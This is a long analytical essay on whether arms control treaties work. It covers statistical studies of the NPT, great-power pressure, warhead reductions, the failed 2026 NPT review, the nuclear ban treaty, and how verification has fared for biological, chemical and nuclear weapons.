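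Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to separate these explanations in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), which covers 1970 to 2000. For each country in each year (a "country-year"), they examined whether the country was pursuing nuclear weapons and whether it acquired them. Simply comparing members with non-members would have been misleading, because states that don't want the bomb join most readily. They therefore estimated how likely each country was to have ratified the treaty, given its other characteristics. Then they matched country-years that were similar in their model, one inside the treaty and one outside, and compared the outcomes.

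CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* estimates that a non-member in its matched sample had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, almost six times the 1.14% chance for a member.

### What the statistics cannot separate

Bressler, who wrote both CSIS analyses, considers this the most credible statistical estimate so far, but he doubts that statistics can ever settle the matter. Governments choose whether to join, and they hide the motive that matters most. A country that never wanted the bomb will join because it gives up nothing by joining. Another may want the bomb but join under pressure from an ally, then be held back by inspectors and the threat of sanctions. In a third, new leaders who want the bomb may inherit a treaty their predecessors signed and find that leaving would reveal their plans. The NPT restrains only the second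 and third countries, but all three claim they never wanted the bomb, and they look the same in the data.

An ideal experiment would run history twice, with and without the treaty, or assign countries to membership by lottery, but nobody can do either. The economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke call a question that no experiment could answer "fundamentally unidentified", and Bressler thinks the question of what the treaty has achieved may be one.

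Matching reduces the problem, but only for characteristics that researchers can measure, as Fuhrmann and Lupu accept. They calculated that an unmeasured factor would have to be quite strong to reverse their finding, but a secret desire for the bomb could well be a strong factor. Their calculation gives some confidence that the treaty reduced the pursuit of weapons, but much less in the particular figures.

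Of 13 earlier quantitative studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, six associated the treaty with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The findings differ partly because so few countries have ever acquired the bomb. Historians disagree about when several secret programmes began and ended, and changing a few dates can change a study's result.

Such comparisons may also understate the treaty's effect. They measure the difference between members and non-members, so they miss anything that held back both. The NPT's export rule, for example, bars members from supplying nuclear material without safeguards to non-members such as Pakistan. If that rule slowed programmes outside the treaty, it narrowed the gap that Fuhrmann and Lupu measured.

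Members may also influence one another. Jeffrey Kaplow, in *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022), argues that states are reluctant to give up the nuclear option unless they expect others to do the same, and that they base this expectation on the treaty's record. Each year with few violations makes the next violation less likely, while widespread cheating would make further violations more likely. He finds this reasoning in Japan's internal debates about nuclear weapons and in Australian and Swiss archives on ratification.

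Kaplow's account weakens the pessimists' case even if they are right about who signs. In an earlier paper, Kaplow (2015) argued that agreements can still affect events even if they only separate states willing to forgo the bomb from those that are not, because governments learn which states to worry about. A country that knows its neighbour has no interest in the bomb has less reason to want one itself.

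### Was it the treaty or the superpowers?

Some of the best-documented reversals of nuclear weapons programmes came from American pressure. Scheinman (2021) attributes the small number of possessors partly to the treaty, but also to cooperation between major powers and American promises to defend allies. He singles out South Korea and Taiwan, where American diplomacy ended undeclared programmes in the 1970s and 1980s.

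Joining the NPT did not stop South Korea or Taiwan from exploring nuclear weapons. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 while its government was exploring a bomb and negotiating to buy a French plutonium plant. It dropped the purchase in early 1976, after American officials warned that its whole security relationship with the United States was at risk. Taiwan closed a research reactor in 1988 at Washington's insistence, after one of its senior nuclear scientists defected to the United States. The United States could apply this pressure because both depended on it for protection, as they would have without the NPT.

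Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, compare the regime to a cartel to explain why the superpowers might have needed a treaty anyway. Each superpower disliked what proliferation did to its own alliances. France built a bomb and left NATO's military command, and China built one and broke with the Soviet Union. The superpowers agreed to force unwilling states to comply, but coercing dozens of countries at once would have been too great a burden, so they also needed a bargain that most states would keep voluntarily. Coe and Vaynman tested this explanation against how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply, and conclude that the regime substantially reduced proliferation.

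The historian Leopoldo Nuti thinks they leave out some of the context, according to an H-Diplo/ISSF discussion of their work. He gives more weight to Soviet fear of a West German bomb, and to the fact that the Soviet Union had matched American nuclear strength, which left each superpower vulnerable to the other. This changes the explanation of why the superpowers cooperated, but not the claim that their cooperation mattered.

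A harder problem for the cartel theory is that the treaty survived the Soviet Union's collapse. As CSIS points out, France, China, Argentina and Brazil joined after the Cold War, and in 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely. But *A subtle call to greatness*, an article on the 1995 extension, argues that a single dominant power might sustain the treaty as well as two. During the Cold War, states that refused to join could play one superpower off against the other. Once the United States had no equal, it had the incentive and the means to press harder. The article credits this dominance with making the treaty permanent even though many members thought it unjust.

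The NPT would probably have mattered much less without American and Soviet backing. It has no enforcement mechanism of its own, so a finding that a member has cheated has consequences only if some government imposes them. North Korea left the treaty in 2003, and sanctions did not stop it from testing a bomb three years later, partly because China was unwilling to let its neighbour collapse.

Pressure has also been unreliable where there was no treaty commitment to support it. Pakistan never joined, and the United States kept sending aid through most of the 1980s because it needed Pakistani help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. Israel never joined either, and from 1969 American presidents stopped asking it to. These cases are weak evidence, since the states with the strongest reasons to want the bomb were the most likely to stay out. Still, a government can more easily overlook a friendly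 state's programme when that state has broken no promise.

Even members have been punished unevenly. Kaplow finds that the more nuclear agreements violators have joined, the less likely they are to face severe penalties. He argues that this is because other governments take a long record of membership as a sign that a state mostly shares the regime's aims. That may be sensible, but it also means that joining agreements can help a state that cheats avoid severe penalties.

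If great-power support explains a good part of the NPT's success, the treaty is in more danger now than its membership suggests. Bell and colleagues (2023) find that every factor behind effective American non-proliferation policy is declining, so the United States will have to offer more for each deal it makes. *Durable institution under fire* raises the same worry about the rise of China and the return of Russia, because the treaty did well with two leading powers and with one, but has little record with three. Kaplow is more hopeful, since fifty years with few violations should themselves discourage new ones, though a single important defection could undo that.

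### Warheads destroyed outside the treaty

The NPT's record on existing arsenals is much weaker. Ramesh Thakur, an Australian scholar and former UN official who supports the ban, writes in *Nuclear Disarmament, the NPT and the Ban Treaty* that in the NPT's first half-century, no agreement concluded under its authority eliminated a single warhead. He acknowledges that the world's stockpile had fallen by about 80% from its Cold War peak when he wrote in 2018, but credits the whole reduction to unilateral decisions and to deals between Washington and Moscow.

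His figures are sound. The stockpile peaked at roughly 70,000 warheads in 1986, and the 12,241 that remained in January 2025 amount to a cut of about 83%. (Williams's figure of 90%, quoted earlier, is higher than these totals support.) The main agreements were these:

| Agreement | What it did | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
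| Parallel pledges by Bush and Gorbachev, 1991 | Withdrew most short-range nuclear weapons | Never binding, and without inspections |
| START I, 1991 | Limited each side to 6,000 warheads, under its counting rules, on 1,600 missiles and bombers | Expired in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | Limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers | Expired in February 2026 |

Thakur's test is strict, though, and the bilateral treaties would fail a version of it too. They limited missiles, bombers and deployed warheads, but none required either country to dismantle a warhead while the other watched. The two governments got rid of most of the warheads because they no longer wanted to keep them after taking them out of service.

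Defenders of the NPT can cite the preambles of START I and New START, which both refer to Article VI, the NPT's promise to negotiate on disarmament. These references show that negotiators knew of the duty and wanted credit for meeting it, but not that they would have kept larger arsenals without it. Both sides had other strong reasons to cut, including saving money and the fear of accidents.

The NPT's contribution is clearer in the break-up of the Soviet Union, which left thousands of warheads in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. In 1992 the three governments promised to join the treaty as non-nuclear-weapon states, and by the end of 1996 all the warheads had gone to Russia. The treaty was not the only reason, since Russia controlled the launch codes and the United States offered money. But it provided a recognised status for the new governments to accept and a shared standard for the other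 powers to demand. Ukraine also obtained a pledge from Russia, the United States and Britain in 1994 to respect its borders. Russia broke that pledge twenty years later, and any possessor now considering disarmament will take that into account.

The legal duty to disarm is stronger than the five nuclear-weapon states have tended to admit. In its 1996 opinion, the International Court of Justice read Article VI as an obligation to pursue in good faith "and bring to a conclusion" negotiations on disarmament. The judges were unanimous on this point, and Thakur notes that they included one from every nuclear-weapon state. Müller and Wunderlich stress that the judges attached no conditions, in answer to governments that want a safer world before they disarm. But the NPT's preamble says that easing international tension would make disarmament easier. Müller and Wunderlich conclude from the history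 that better relations and arms cuts have helped each other, with neither consistently coming first.

On balance, bringing the possessors into the treaty seems to have given everyone else a legal claim that the possessors have honoured when it suited them. Thakur himself values the treaty's "very substantial and invaluable security achievements" and thinks it has exhausted its usefulness only for disarmament.

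### New START ends and a third review fails

Both routes to smaller arsenals were closed by mid-2026. New START expired in February, leaving the two largest arsenals under no treaty limit. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and in 2023 Russia suspended its participation but said it would keep to the limits. The Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favours military restraint, puts the cost of the planned American nuclear modernisation at nearly $2 trillion.

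NPT members met in New York for four weeks that spring and could not agree even to ask for a replacement for New START. An early draft of their final document called on the United States and Russia to begin talks on one, but negotiators removed that passage, along with an expression of concern about North Korea's nuclear programme, Geo News reported.

The decisive dispute was about Iran. On the first day, the United States objected at length when the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mainly developing countries, nominated Iran as one of 35 largely ceremonial vice-presidents. By the last day, the drafters had cut the draft to eight pages, and paragraph 15 said that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that the American delegation insisted on language about Iran and the Iranian delegation rejected it. Iran also objected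 because the drafters had removed a passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under international safeguards.

Each side accused the other of breaking the bargain. The United States said Iran was violating its obligations and keeping inspectors out of the sites bombed in 2025, according to Outlook India's *UN Nuclear Treaty Conference Ends Without Consensus Amid US-Iran Clash*. Iran and its supporters replied that two nuclear-armed states had attacked a country without nuclear weapons. On 22 May the conference president, Do Hung Viet, decided not to put the text forward. He said no single state had blocked it and called a third failure in a row "disastrous for this regime".

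Experts disagree about how significant this is. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, sees a pattern of reviews deadlocking over one regional issue and recommends that future conferences not concentrate on such issues. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) finds a deeper problem. Russia alone blocked agreement in 2022, but in 2026 several countries were ready to block it, and the five nuclear-weapon states were divided among themselves and unwilling to talk seriously about disarmament.

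The drafting history supports Chatham House's view. Even if the United States and Iran had settled their dispute, the document would have contained little, because delegates had already removed so much to avoid other disputes. *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) reports that divisions over the treaty's three main subjects, disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy, continued in November.

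No NPT review has produced an agreed final document since 2010, but members' duties under the treaty continue, and inspectors keep working where governments admit them. The failed reviews damage the expectation that the five nuclear-weapon states will ever be held to account under Article VI. Without that expectation, the other members have fewer reasons to accept tighter inspections or to punish a country that cheats.

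### Does the ban treaty make this worse?

Critics of the ban argue that it weakens the NPT by conflicting with it legally, drawing effort away from it, dividing its members and giving them an excuse to leave. Some add that weakening the American nuclear umbrella could push the countries under it to build their own bombs. There is little evidence for this last claim so far, because none of the main umbrella states has joined the ban.

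The legal argument rests on Article 18 of the ban treaty, which leaves members' duties under existing agreements unchanged "where those obligations are consistent with the Treaty". Critics infer that the ban overrides the NPT where the two treaties differ. Müller and Wunderlich answer that this matters only if the two impose contradictory duties, and they find no contradiction for states without nuclear weapons. A country can obey both a rule against acquiring the bomb and a broader rule against having anything to do with it.

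They say critics overlooked a possible gap in the ban treaty, which doesn't repeat the NPT's rule against exporting nuclear material without safeguards. They think the treaty's general prohibition on assistance covers such exports. That is probably right for an export that would clearly help a weapons programme, but less certain for one with an innocent purpose. The gap has no practical effect while ban members also belong to the NPT, because its export rule still binds them.

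The negotiators did not make NPT membership a condition of joining the ban, although some delegations wanted it, so a state could in theory leave the NPT and keep only the ban. The ban would still forbid it to acquire weapons, and the ban's Article 3 would oblige it to keep its existing safeguards. But it would leave the NPT's review conferences and drop some of its commitments to other NPT members, such as the export rule. No ban member has done this, and the ban's preamble calls the NPT the cornerstone of the disarmament and non-proliferation regime.

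A few supporters of the ban have nevertheless recommended leaving the NPT. The academics Joelien Pretorius and Tom Sauer (a co-author of the stigma study discussed earlier) argued in *Ditch the NPT* (2021) that non-nuclear states should abandon a treaty that legitimises five arsenals and rely on the ban. A year earlier, Müller and Wunderlich had written that nothing the leading advocates said or did suggested they wanted this. That was true of governments and the main campaign, which insist that the treaties support each other, and no government has adopted the proposal.

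It is harder to judge whether the ban draws effort away from the NPT. Foreign ministries in small countries have few disarmament specialists, so work on the ban leaves them less time for the NPT. But disarmament talks had stalled years before the ban negotiations began, so it is difficult to name any agreement that the ban displaced. A weaker NPT would not obviously help the ban either, because the ban's members depend on NPT inspections to know what their neighbours are doing.

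The charge that the ban divides NPT members has more substance, but most of the division predates the ban. Non-nuclear states had long demanded progress on disarmament before they would accept stricter non-proliferation rules. At the 2015 review, two years before the ban, the Western nuclear-weapon states and Russia together attacked the Swiss diplomat Benno Laggner, who was trying to write a text that reflected both camps' views. Müller and Wunderlich trace the worst of the split to the 2005 review and regard the ban as a product of that split.

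Müller and Wunderlich also criticize some of the ban's supporters for portraying their opponents as inhumane, militaristic or racist while ignoring human rights abuses by governments on their own side. The ban's opponents have put pressure on governments that were thinking of signing. Müller and Wunderlich think this hostility harms both treaties, because any disarmament will need cooperation between people who have stopped treating each other as legitimate partners. The two treaties can therefore support or undermine each other, depending on how governments behave.

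They ask fairly little of each side. Governments that rely on deterrence should admit that disarmament must eventually end in a complete prohibition, and campaigners should admit that someone still has to work out practical steps for reducing arsenals. Both could support hotlines, lower alert levels or notice of military exercises, since both want to avoid a nuclear war. NATO could remove American bombs from Europe while keeping a deterrent at sea and in the air. They also propose that NPT members promise that only a later review conference, not a single government, can cancel an agreed commitment. That addresses what went wrong in 2005, although a government willing to break its earlier commitments might break this promise too.

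The claim that the ban harms the NPT is hard to test if everything depends on how states behave, but several years of behaviour are now on record. If the ban were damaging the NPT, its members would probably leave the older treaty, loosen their safeguards or block NPT reviews over the ban. No member of the ban treaty has left the NPT. The 2015 review failed over the Middle East, the 2022 review over a Ukrainian nuclear power plant that Russia had occupied, and the 2026 review over Iran. The draft that Russia rejected in 2022 recorded the ban treaty's adoption and entry into force, so the other four nuclear-weapon states were apparently prepared to accept a mention of it.

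The ban could also do harm that meeting records would not show, because a government that resents it may be less willing to compromise in an NPT meeting. Supporters also promised that the ban would help the NPT, but there is little sign that it has. The nuclear-weapon states offered no more on disarmament in 2026 than they had before the ban existed.

The countries now closest to leaving the NPT have reasons other than the ban. Iran, which has not signed the ban, threatens to withdraw after attacks on its nuclear sites. Politicians in South Korea and some other American allies discuss building a bomb because they doubt that the United States would defend them. If Washington let these allies build one, a possessor that helped write the NPT would be dropping the treaty's main rule for its friends. Dalton (2026) expects that if Washington also abandoned the non-proliferation system altogether,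 the result would be more nuclear crises, arms races and a greater risk of nuclear use, with severe harm to the United States and the allies themselves. He urges Washington to make its policy on such allies clear.

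## Does a ban need verification to hold?

Critics of the nuclear ban treaty say no such ban can hold without strong inspections. Its supporters answer that states obey many rules without inspections. Governments have tried bans with and without inspections on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Whether they hold depends on how easily a state can cheat in secret and what happens to it if others find out.

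### When does cheating pay?

A government that considers only its own interests will keep a treaty if it would gain less by cheating than it should expect to lose. The expected loss is the chance that others detect the violation in time, multiplied by the harm the government would then suffer:

*gain from cheating < chance of timely detection × loss after detection*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a secret weapon is worth 10 units to a government and that sanctions would do the government 40 units of harm. Cheating then does it more harm than good, on average, once the chance of detection rises above one in four. But this holds only if sanctions always follow detection, and often they don't.

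| Chance of timely detection | Chance that sanctions follow | Expected loss | Does cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 20 | No |
| 20% | 100% | 8 | Yes |
| 100% | 10% | 4 | Yes |
| 100% | 0% | 0 | Yes |

In the last two rows, inspectors catch every violation, but the government still does better by cheating. Inspectors must also catch violations early, because a state that has finished its weapon can use it to deter punishment.

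NTI's *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?* likewise separates verification (detecting and reporting a violation) from the political response. For nuclear material, the IAEA handles verification and reports violations to the UN Security Council, which decides how to respond. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto sanctions.

A norm against a weapon can discourage cheating on a ban. A government that comes to see the weapon as useless or shameful gains less from having it, and partners that care about the rule are more likely to punish a violation. A strong norm could therefore, in theory, make up for weak inspections, at least where the temptation to cheat is small.

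### Why states refuse inspections

States could solve the problem of secret cheating by letting inspectors in, but they rarely do, so cheating can't be the only problem. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain this with a model of two states. The first may arm in secret, and the second tries to detect this and can respond by attacking or by arming too. A deal lets both sides avoid arming and fighting, and the first state receives a reward for as long as the second doesn't catch it cheating.

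In the simplest deal there are no inspections, and the second state relies on its own spies and satellites. Such a deal can hold when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The right side is the expected gain from one round of secret arming. The attempt costs k and succeeds with probability λ. Success is worth W to the state, compared with the V it would get if the other side caught and punished it. The left side is the expected loss. S is the value the deal creates, which cheating would destroy. The state loses its reward if the attempt succeeds, because the new weapon then becomes public. It also loses the reward if the attempt fails and the other side detects it, which happens with probability τ. The factor δ, slightly below 1, discounts results that come one round later.

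Suppose, again using invented numbers, that S is 20, W − V is 60, k is 1 and δ is 0.99. If each round of arming has a 10% chance of success, the deal can hold when the other side would detect at least 17% of failed attempts. If the chance of success is 20%, the other side must detect at least 44%. A state that can build a weapon quickly therefore needs much closer monitoring.

Inspectors can raise the chance of detecting cheating, but a visit to check that a base holds no banned weapons may also show how to attack the base or how weak its garrison is. Coe and Vaynman conclude that a deal needs enough openness to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would do better by attacking. If one government needs a 44% chance of detecting cheating to be reassured, but anything above 30% would reveal enough to make an attack attractive, no level of inspection will satisfy both governments.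 In their model, a deal is always possible without this trade-off, however strong the temptation to cheat.

The trade-off is worst for weapons that are small, quick to make and similar to civilian products, and for states that keep many other secrets at the same sites. A ban also needs closer monitoring than a numerical limit. Ten hidden warheads could be decisive if two rivals are supposed to have none, but would change little if each is allowed a hundred.

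Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three sets of negotiations. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to keep watch on Germany. The powers managed to limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor on its own. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein, so it obstructed them even though it had suspended its banned programmes by 1996.

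The Iraqi case fits the theory well, though Saddam also had reason to keep Iran guessing about his weapons. The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the cases are important, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

Israel and the United States attacked safeguarded sites in Iran in 2025, which illustrates the danger to a state that admits inspectors. Both attackers had extensive intelligence from their own sources, so inspections may have added little to their targeting. But other governments may conclude that inspections offer no protection from attack.

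Political change can ease the trade-off. In a 2026 book on adversaries and arms control, Vaynman argues that a new leader or domestic unrest can make agreement possible. Governments that had expected deception may then take a calculated risk on a deal with intensive verification.

### Biological weapons: possessors inside, no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain belonged from the start. The convention has no inspectorate. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

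President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. At about the same time, the Soviet government decided to build a large one around new biotechnology (Zilinskas, 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). In 1973, a year after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that made medicines and vaccines and also developed weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat* describes some forty facilities, with about half the staff working on new weapons and half on cures and antidotes.

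The Soviet Union and then Russia broke the convention for nearly two decades, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Outsiders learned the full scale of the programme only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. The one serious warning before then came in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The United States suspected a leak but had no right to inspect the site.

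Inspections might also have reassured the Soviet Union about the United States. In the late 1960s, American agencies fed Moscow false information that implied a secret American weapons programme. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake" in their history, which the Federation of American Scientists summarises in *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The deception may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the United States had never ended its programme. That belief was probably not the main reason for the Soviet programme, but the convention provided no way to correct it.

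Inspectors might not have caught the Soviet biological weapons programme. The equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and laboratory staff can destroy the evidence quickly. American and British experts who visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 left convinced that the work was offensive, but their hosts denied it and the experts could not prove it.

Members of the convention spent years negotiating a system of inspections, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. The American government argued that inspections would miss cheats while exposing American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. This is almost exactly the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe. In 2022 the members created a working group whose subjects include verification. The group was still discussing the text on compliance in February 2026, according to CBW Events'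 *The BWC Working Group* (2026), and UNODA scheduled another session for August.

The convention has at least made biological weapons disreputable, and no government now admits to having them. But this stigma led the Soviet government to hide its programme rather than end it. The norm held better in the United States, where Nixon had already decided that a country with nuclear weapons gained little from biological ones.

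### Chemical weapons: inspections and what they missed

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but not their possession. Many states, including the Soviet Union, reserved the right to use them against an enemy that used them first. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* notes that the Soviet Union treated the protocol as a no-first-use pledge and continued to develop biological weapons.

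The Geneva Protocol's record was mixed. The European armies had large stocks of gas but did not use it against one another on the battlefield in the Second World War. The norm against gas deserves only part of the credit, because each side also feared retaliation. Italy gassed Ethiopians in the 1930s and Iraq gassed Iranians in the 1980s. Both attackers had joined the protocol, and neither faced an enemy that could retaliate with gas. These attacks became known without inspectors, but the protocol set no penalty for them. The Security Council's statements during the Iran–Iraq war condemned the use of chemical weapons without imposing sanctions on Iraq.

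The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 banned possession too and created an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members declare their stocks and factories, destroy the weapons while inspectors watch, and accept routine visits to chemical plants. The convention also limits trade in certain chemicals with non-members. A member can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, but none has. By July 2023 members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes, most of them Russian and American.

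Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb the government's forces. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and a multinational operation removed them within a year. That was a considerable success during a civil war, and it owed a lot to the threat of force. But Syria had not declared everything, and OPCW investigators later attributed several further chlorine and sarin attacks to its air force.

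Detection was working in Syria by 2017, but Russia protected its ally by using its Security Council veto to block the renewal of a joint UN–OPCW investigation. The convention's members voted to suspend some of Syria's rights in 2021, a small penalty for a government fighting for survival. Inspectors gained much freer access only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the OPCW then said it wanted to examine more than 100 sites.

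Russia's case also shows how a state can satisfy inspectors and still break the rule. It finished destroying its declared stock in 2017. In March 2018, attackers in England poisoned a former Russian spy with Novichok, a Russian nerve agent. Britain blames the Russian state, which denies it. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven scientists and two laboratories over that attack and the death of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The sanctions came from one government, eight years after the Novichok attack, and are too small to deter a major power.

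Even so, the destruction of 72,000 tonnes matters more than these violations for most purposes. The remaining hidden stocks are enough to murder individuals or terrorise a town, but they fall far short of what Cold War armies had ready for the battlefield.

### How nuclear safeguards work

An IAEA inspection resembles a financial audit. The operator of a plant records how much nuclear material it holds, receives and ships. Inspectors check the records, weigh and sample the material, and use seals and cameras to make sure that nobody moves it between visits. They then calculate the material unaccounted for:

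*opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 800 and ships 780, it should have 520 left. If inspectors measure 516, four kilograms are unaccounted for. Somebody may have taken them, they may be stuck in the pipes, or the measurements may be wrong.

The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount a state needs for one bomb. At a large plant that receives 800 kilograms, a 1% measurement error is also eight kilograms, so accounting alone cannot rule out the loss of a bomb's worth. This is why cameras and seals matter. The agency aims to detect a diversion of separated plutonium within about a month, because a state could turn it into bomb parts in weeks.

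Accounting shows only whether declared material is where it should be. During the 1980s Iraq passed its inspections while working to enrich uranium in places it had not declared, including buildings at the Tuwaitha research centre, which inspectors visited regularly. American intelligence also missed the extent of the programme. Inspectors discovered it only after the 1991 war, when the Security Council gave them far wider powers than the NPT does.

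The IAEA did better in North Korea, where inspections began in 1992. The government said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion, but decay products in the inspectors' samples showed that it had done so several times, so it probably had more plutonium than it admitted. American satellite photographs also showed two sites that seemed to contain undeclared waste. When the agency demanded access in February 1993, North Korea refused, and a month later it announced it would leave the NPT.

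The detection was prompt and accurate, but the response was weak. The Security Council asked North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions, which China opposed. A 1994 deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme for eight years, so detection at least delayed the programme. After the deal collapsed, North Korea left the treaty and built a bomb.

The agency responded to both failures with the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary addition to a state's existing safeguards. A state that joins must report on a wider range of activities, including uranium mines, research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice, sometimes within two hours, and can take samples from surfaces, where a few particles may reveal secret enrichment. More than 140 states have a protocol in force.

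Müller and Wunderlich write that the Additional Protocol offers leverage against secret activities and that standard safeguards offer none. This slightly understates standard safeguards, since the IAEA used a standard agreement to demand access in North Korea. Such demands are rare and confrontational, though, while the protocol makes wider access routine. But the states that worry their neighbours most can decline to sign the protocol.

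### The test ban that never came into force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions. Its rule for taking effect is exceptionally strict, because 44 named countries must all ratify it first, and nine have not. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified it; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Tonga became the 179th party in July 2026, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), but this did not bring the treaty closer to taking effect because Tonga is not one of the 44.

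The treaty's monitoring system operates anyway. Around 300 stations and laboratories record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and the air, and radioactive particles. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that runs the system, says in AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026) that it can detect even a relatively small nuclear explosion anywhere in the world. The system's detection of North Korea's first test in 2006 supports his claim down to quite low yields, since that explosion was probably equivalent to less than a thousand tonnes of TNT.

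Countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before the treaty opened for signature and fewer than a dozen afterwards. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and only North Korea has done so since, most recently on 3 September 2017. *Good news* (Lendon, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the current period without a nuclear explosion became the longest since 1945. No test after North Korea's had come to light by the treaty's thirtieth anniversary that September. Most nuclear-armed states have therefore spent decades following a rule that does not legally bind them.

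This is partly because the older possessors lose little by obeying. The United States has carried out 1,030 tests, about half the world's total, and can maintain its warheads with computer simulations and laboratory experiments. In November 1999 Madeleine Albright, then secretary of state, praised the treaty for "locking in a technological status quo that is highly favorable to us" (quoted in Philippe and Mian, *The TPNW and nuclear disarmament verification*). But the Senate had rejected the treaty a month earlier, partly because opponents doubted that anyone could detect very small tests.

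Those doubts returned in 2019, when the State Department began to question whether Russia and China fully observe the moratoriums they claim to follow. The network might not detect a very small nuclear explosion in a strong container underground, and inspectors can visit a suspected site only if the treaty comes into force. On 30 October 2025 President Trump said that he had ordered the Defense Department to start testing "on an equal basis" with Russia and China, which he accused of testing secretly. Both deny it. Vladimir Putin ordered preparations a week later, but his deputy foreign minister said that Russia would test only if the United States did so first.

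Each government's restraint thus depends on the others'. That makes the norm fragile, because one open test could lead to several more. It also makes the monitoring network valuable, because each government can see that the others have not carried out a large test. The disagreement is about explosions near or below the network's detection limit.

The treaty's status is now also part of the dispute. The Russian newspaper Kommersant explains that Russia withdrew its ratification to match the American position and blames the United States for keeping the treaty out of force. Floyd has suggested that China, Russia and the United States ratify together, so that none has to go first.

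### Is the nuclear ban weak on verification?

Critics of the nuclear ban treaty object first to its safeguards rules for members that never had the bomb. The treaty requires these members to have standard safeguards, the kind that failed to detect Iraq's programme, but not an Additional Protocol. Negotiators considered a higher standard but gave way to a group of states that resisted it.

Members of the ban keep the inspection duties they had under the NPT, including any Additional Protocol. Venezuela joined without a protocol, although Müller and Wunderlich write as if every member had one. The ban hasn't weakened inspections for any member, but it was a missed chance to strengthen them, and the states that refused stricter checks gave critics an easy argument.

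The second complaint is that nobody has worked out how to verify that a possessor has disarmed. The treaty leaves this to a "competent international authority", which members had still not chosen when Philippe and Mian wrote in 2022. Müller and Wunderlich call the authority "nebulous" and think the terms for possessors impractical. But they accept that the negotiators lacked the expertise to write detailed rules. Only possessors know how to dismantle their warheads, and they had refused to attend the negotiations. Müller and Wunderlich also accept that the treaty sets out a procedure for a possessor to help design the rules.

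This is a reasonable defence of a treaty written in 2017, but it leaves a problem that Williams traces to 1946. That June, the United States proposed that an international agency take control of atomic energy before existing bombs were destroyed. The Soviet Union proposed to ban and destroy the bombs first and settle the rest afterwards. The United States rejected the Soviet plans because they lacked verification, and the Soviet Union objected that the American plans would preserve an American monopoly. The 2017 treaty follows the Soviet order, and the states that possess nuclear weapons still object that it lacks verification.

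Philippe and Mian, who work on nuclear disarmament at Princeton, think that the critics are judging the treaty by the wrong model. Cold War inspections served rivals who kept their weapons and distrusted each other, so they concentrated on counting missiles while protecting secrets. A state that joins the ban will have decided to give up its whole nuclear weapons programme, and it will want others to believe it. They propose that it demonstrate the change through several kinds of evidence:

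- Leaders announce the decision, parliament votes on it, and new laws make work on nuclear weapons a crime.
- The state opens its sites to visitors, destroys missiles and bombers in public, and closes or converts laboratories and factories while satellites watch.
- It records the history of its programme at the start and locks the files with cryptography, so that it can release them later and prove that nobody has altered them.
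- Citizens have a right and a duty to report forbidden work, and the law protects them when they do.

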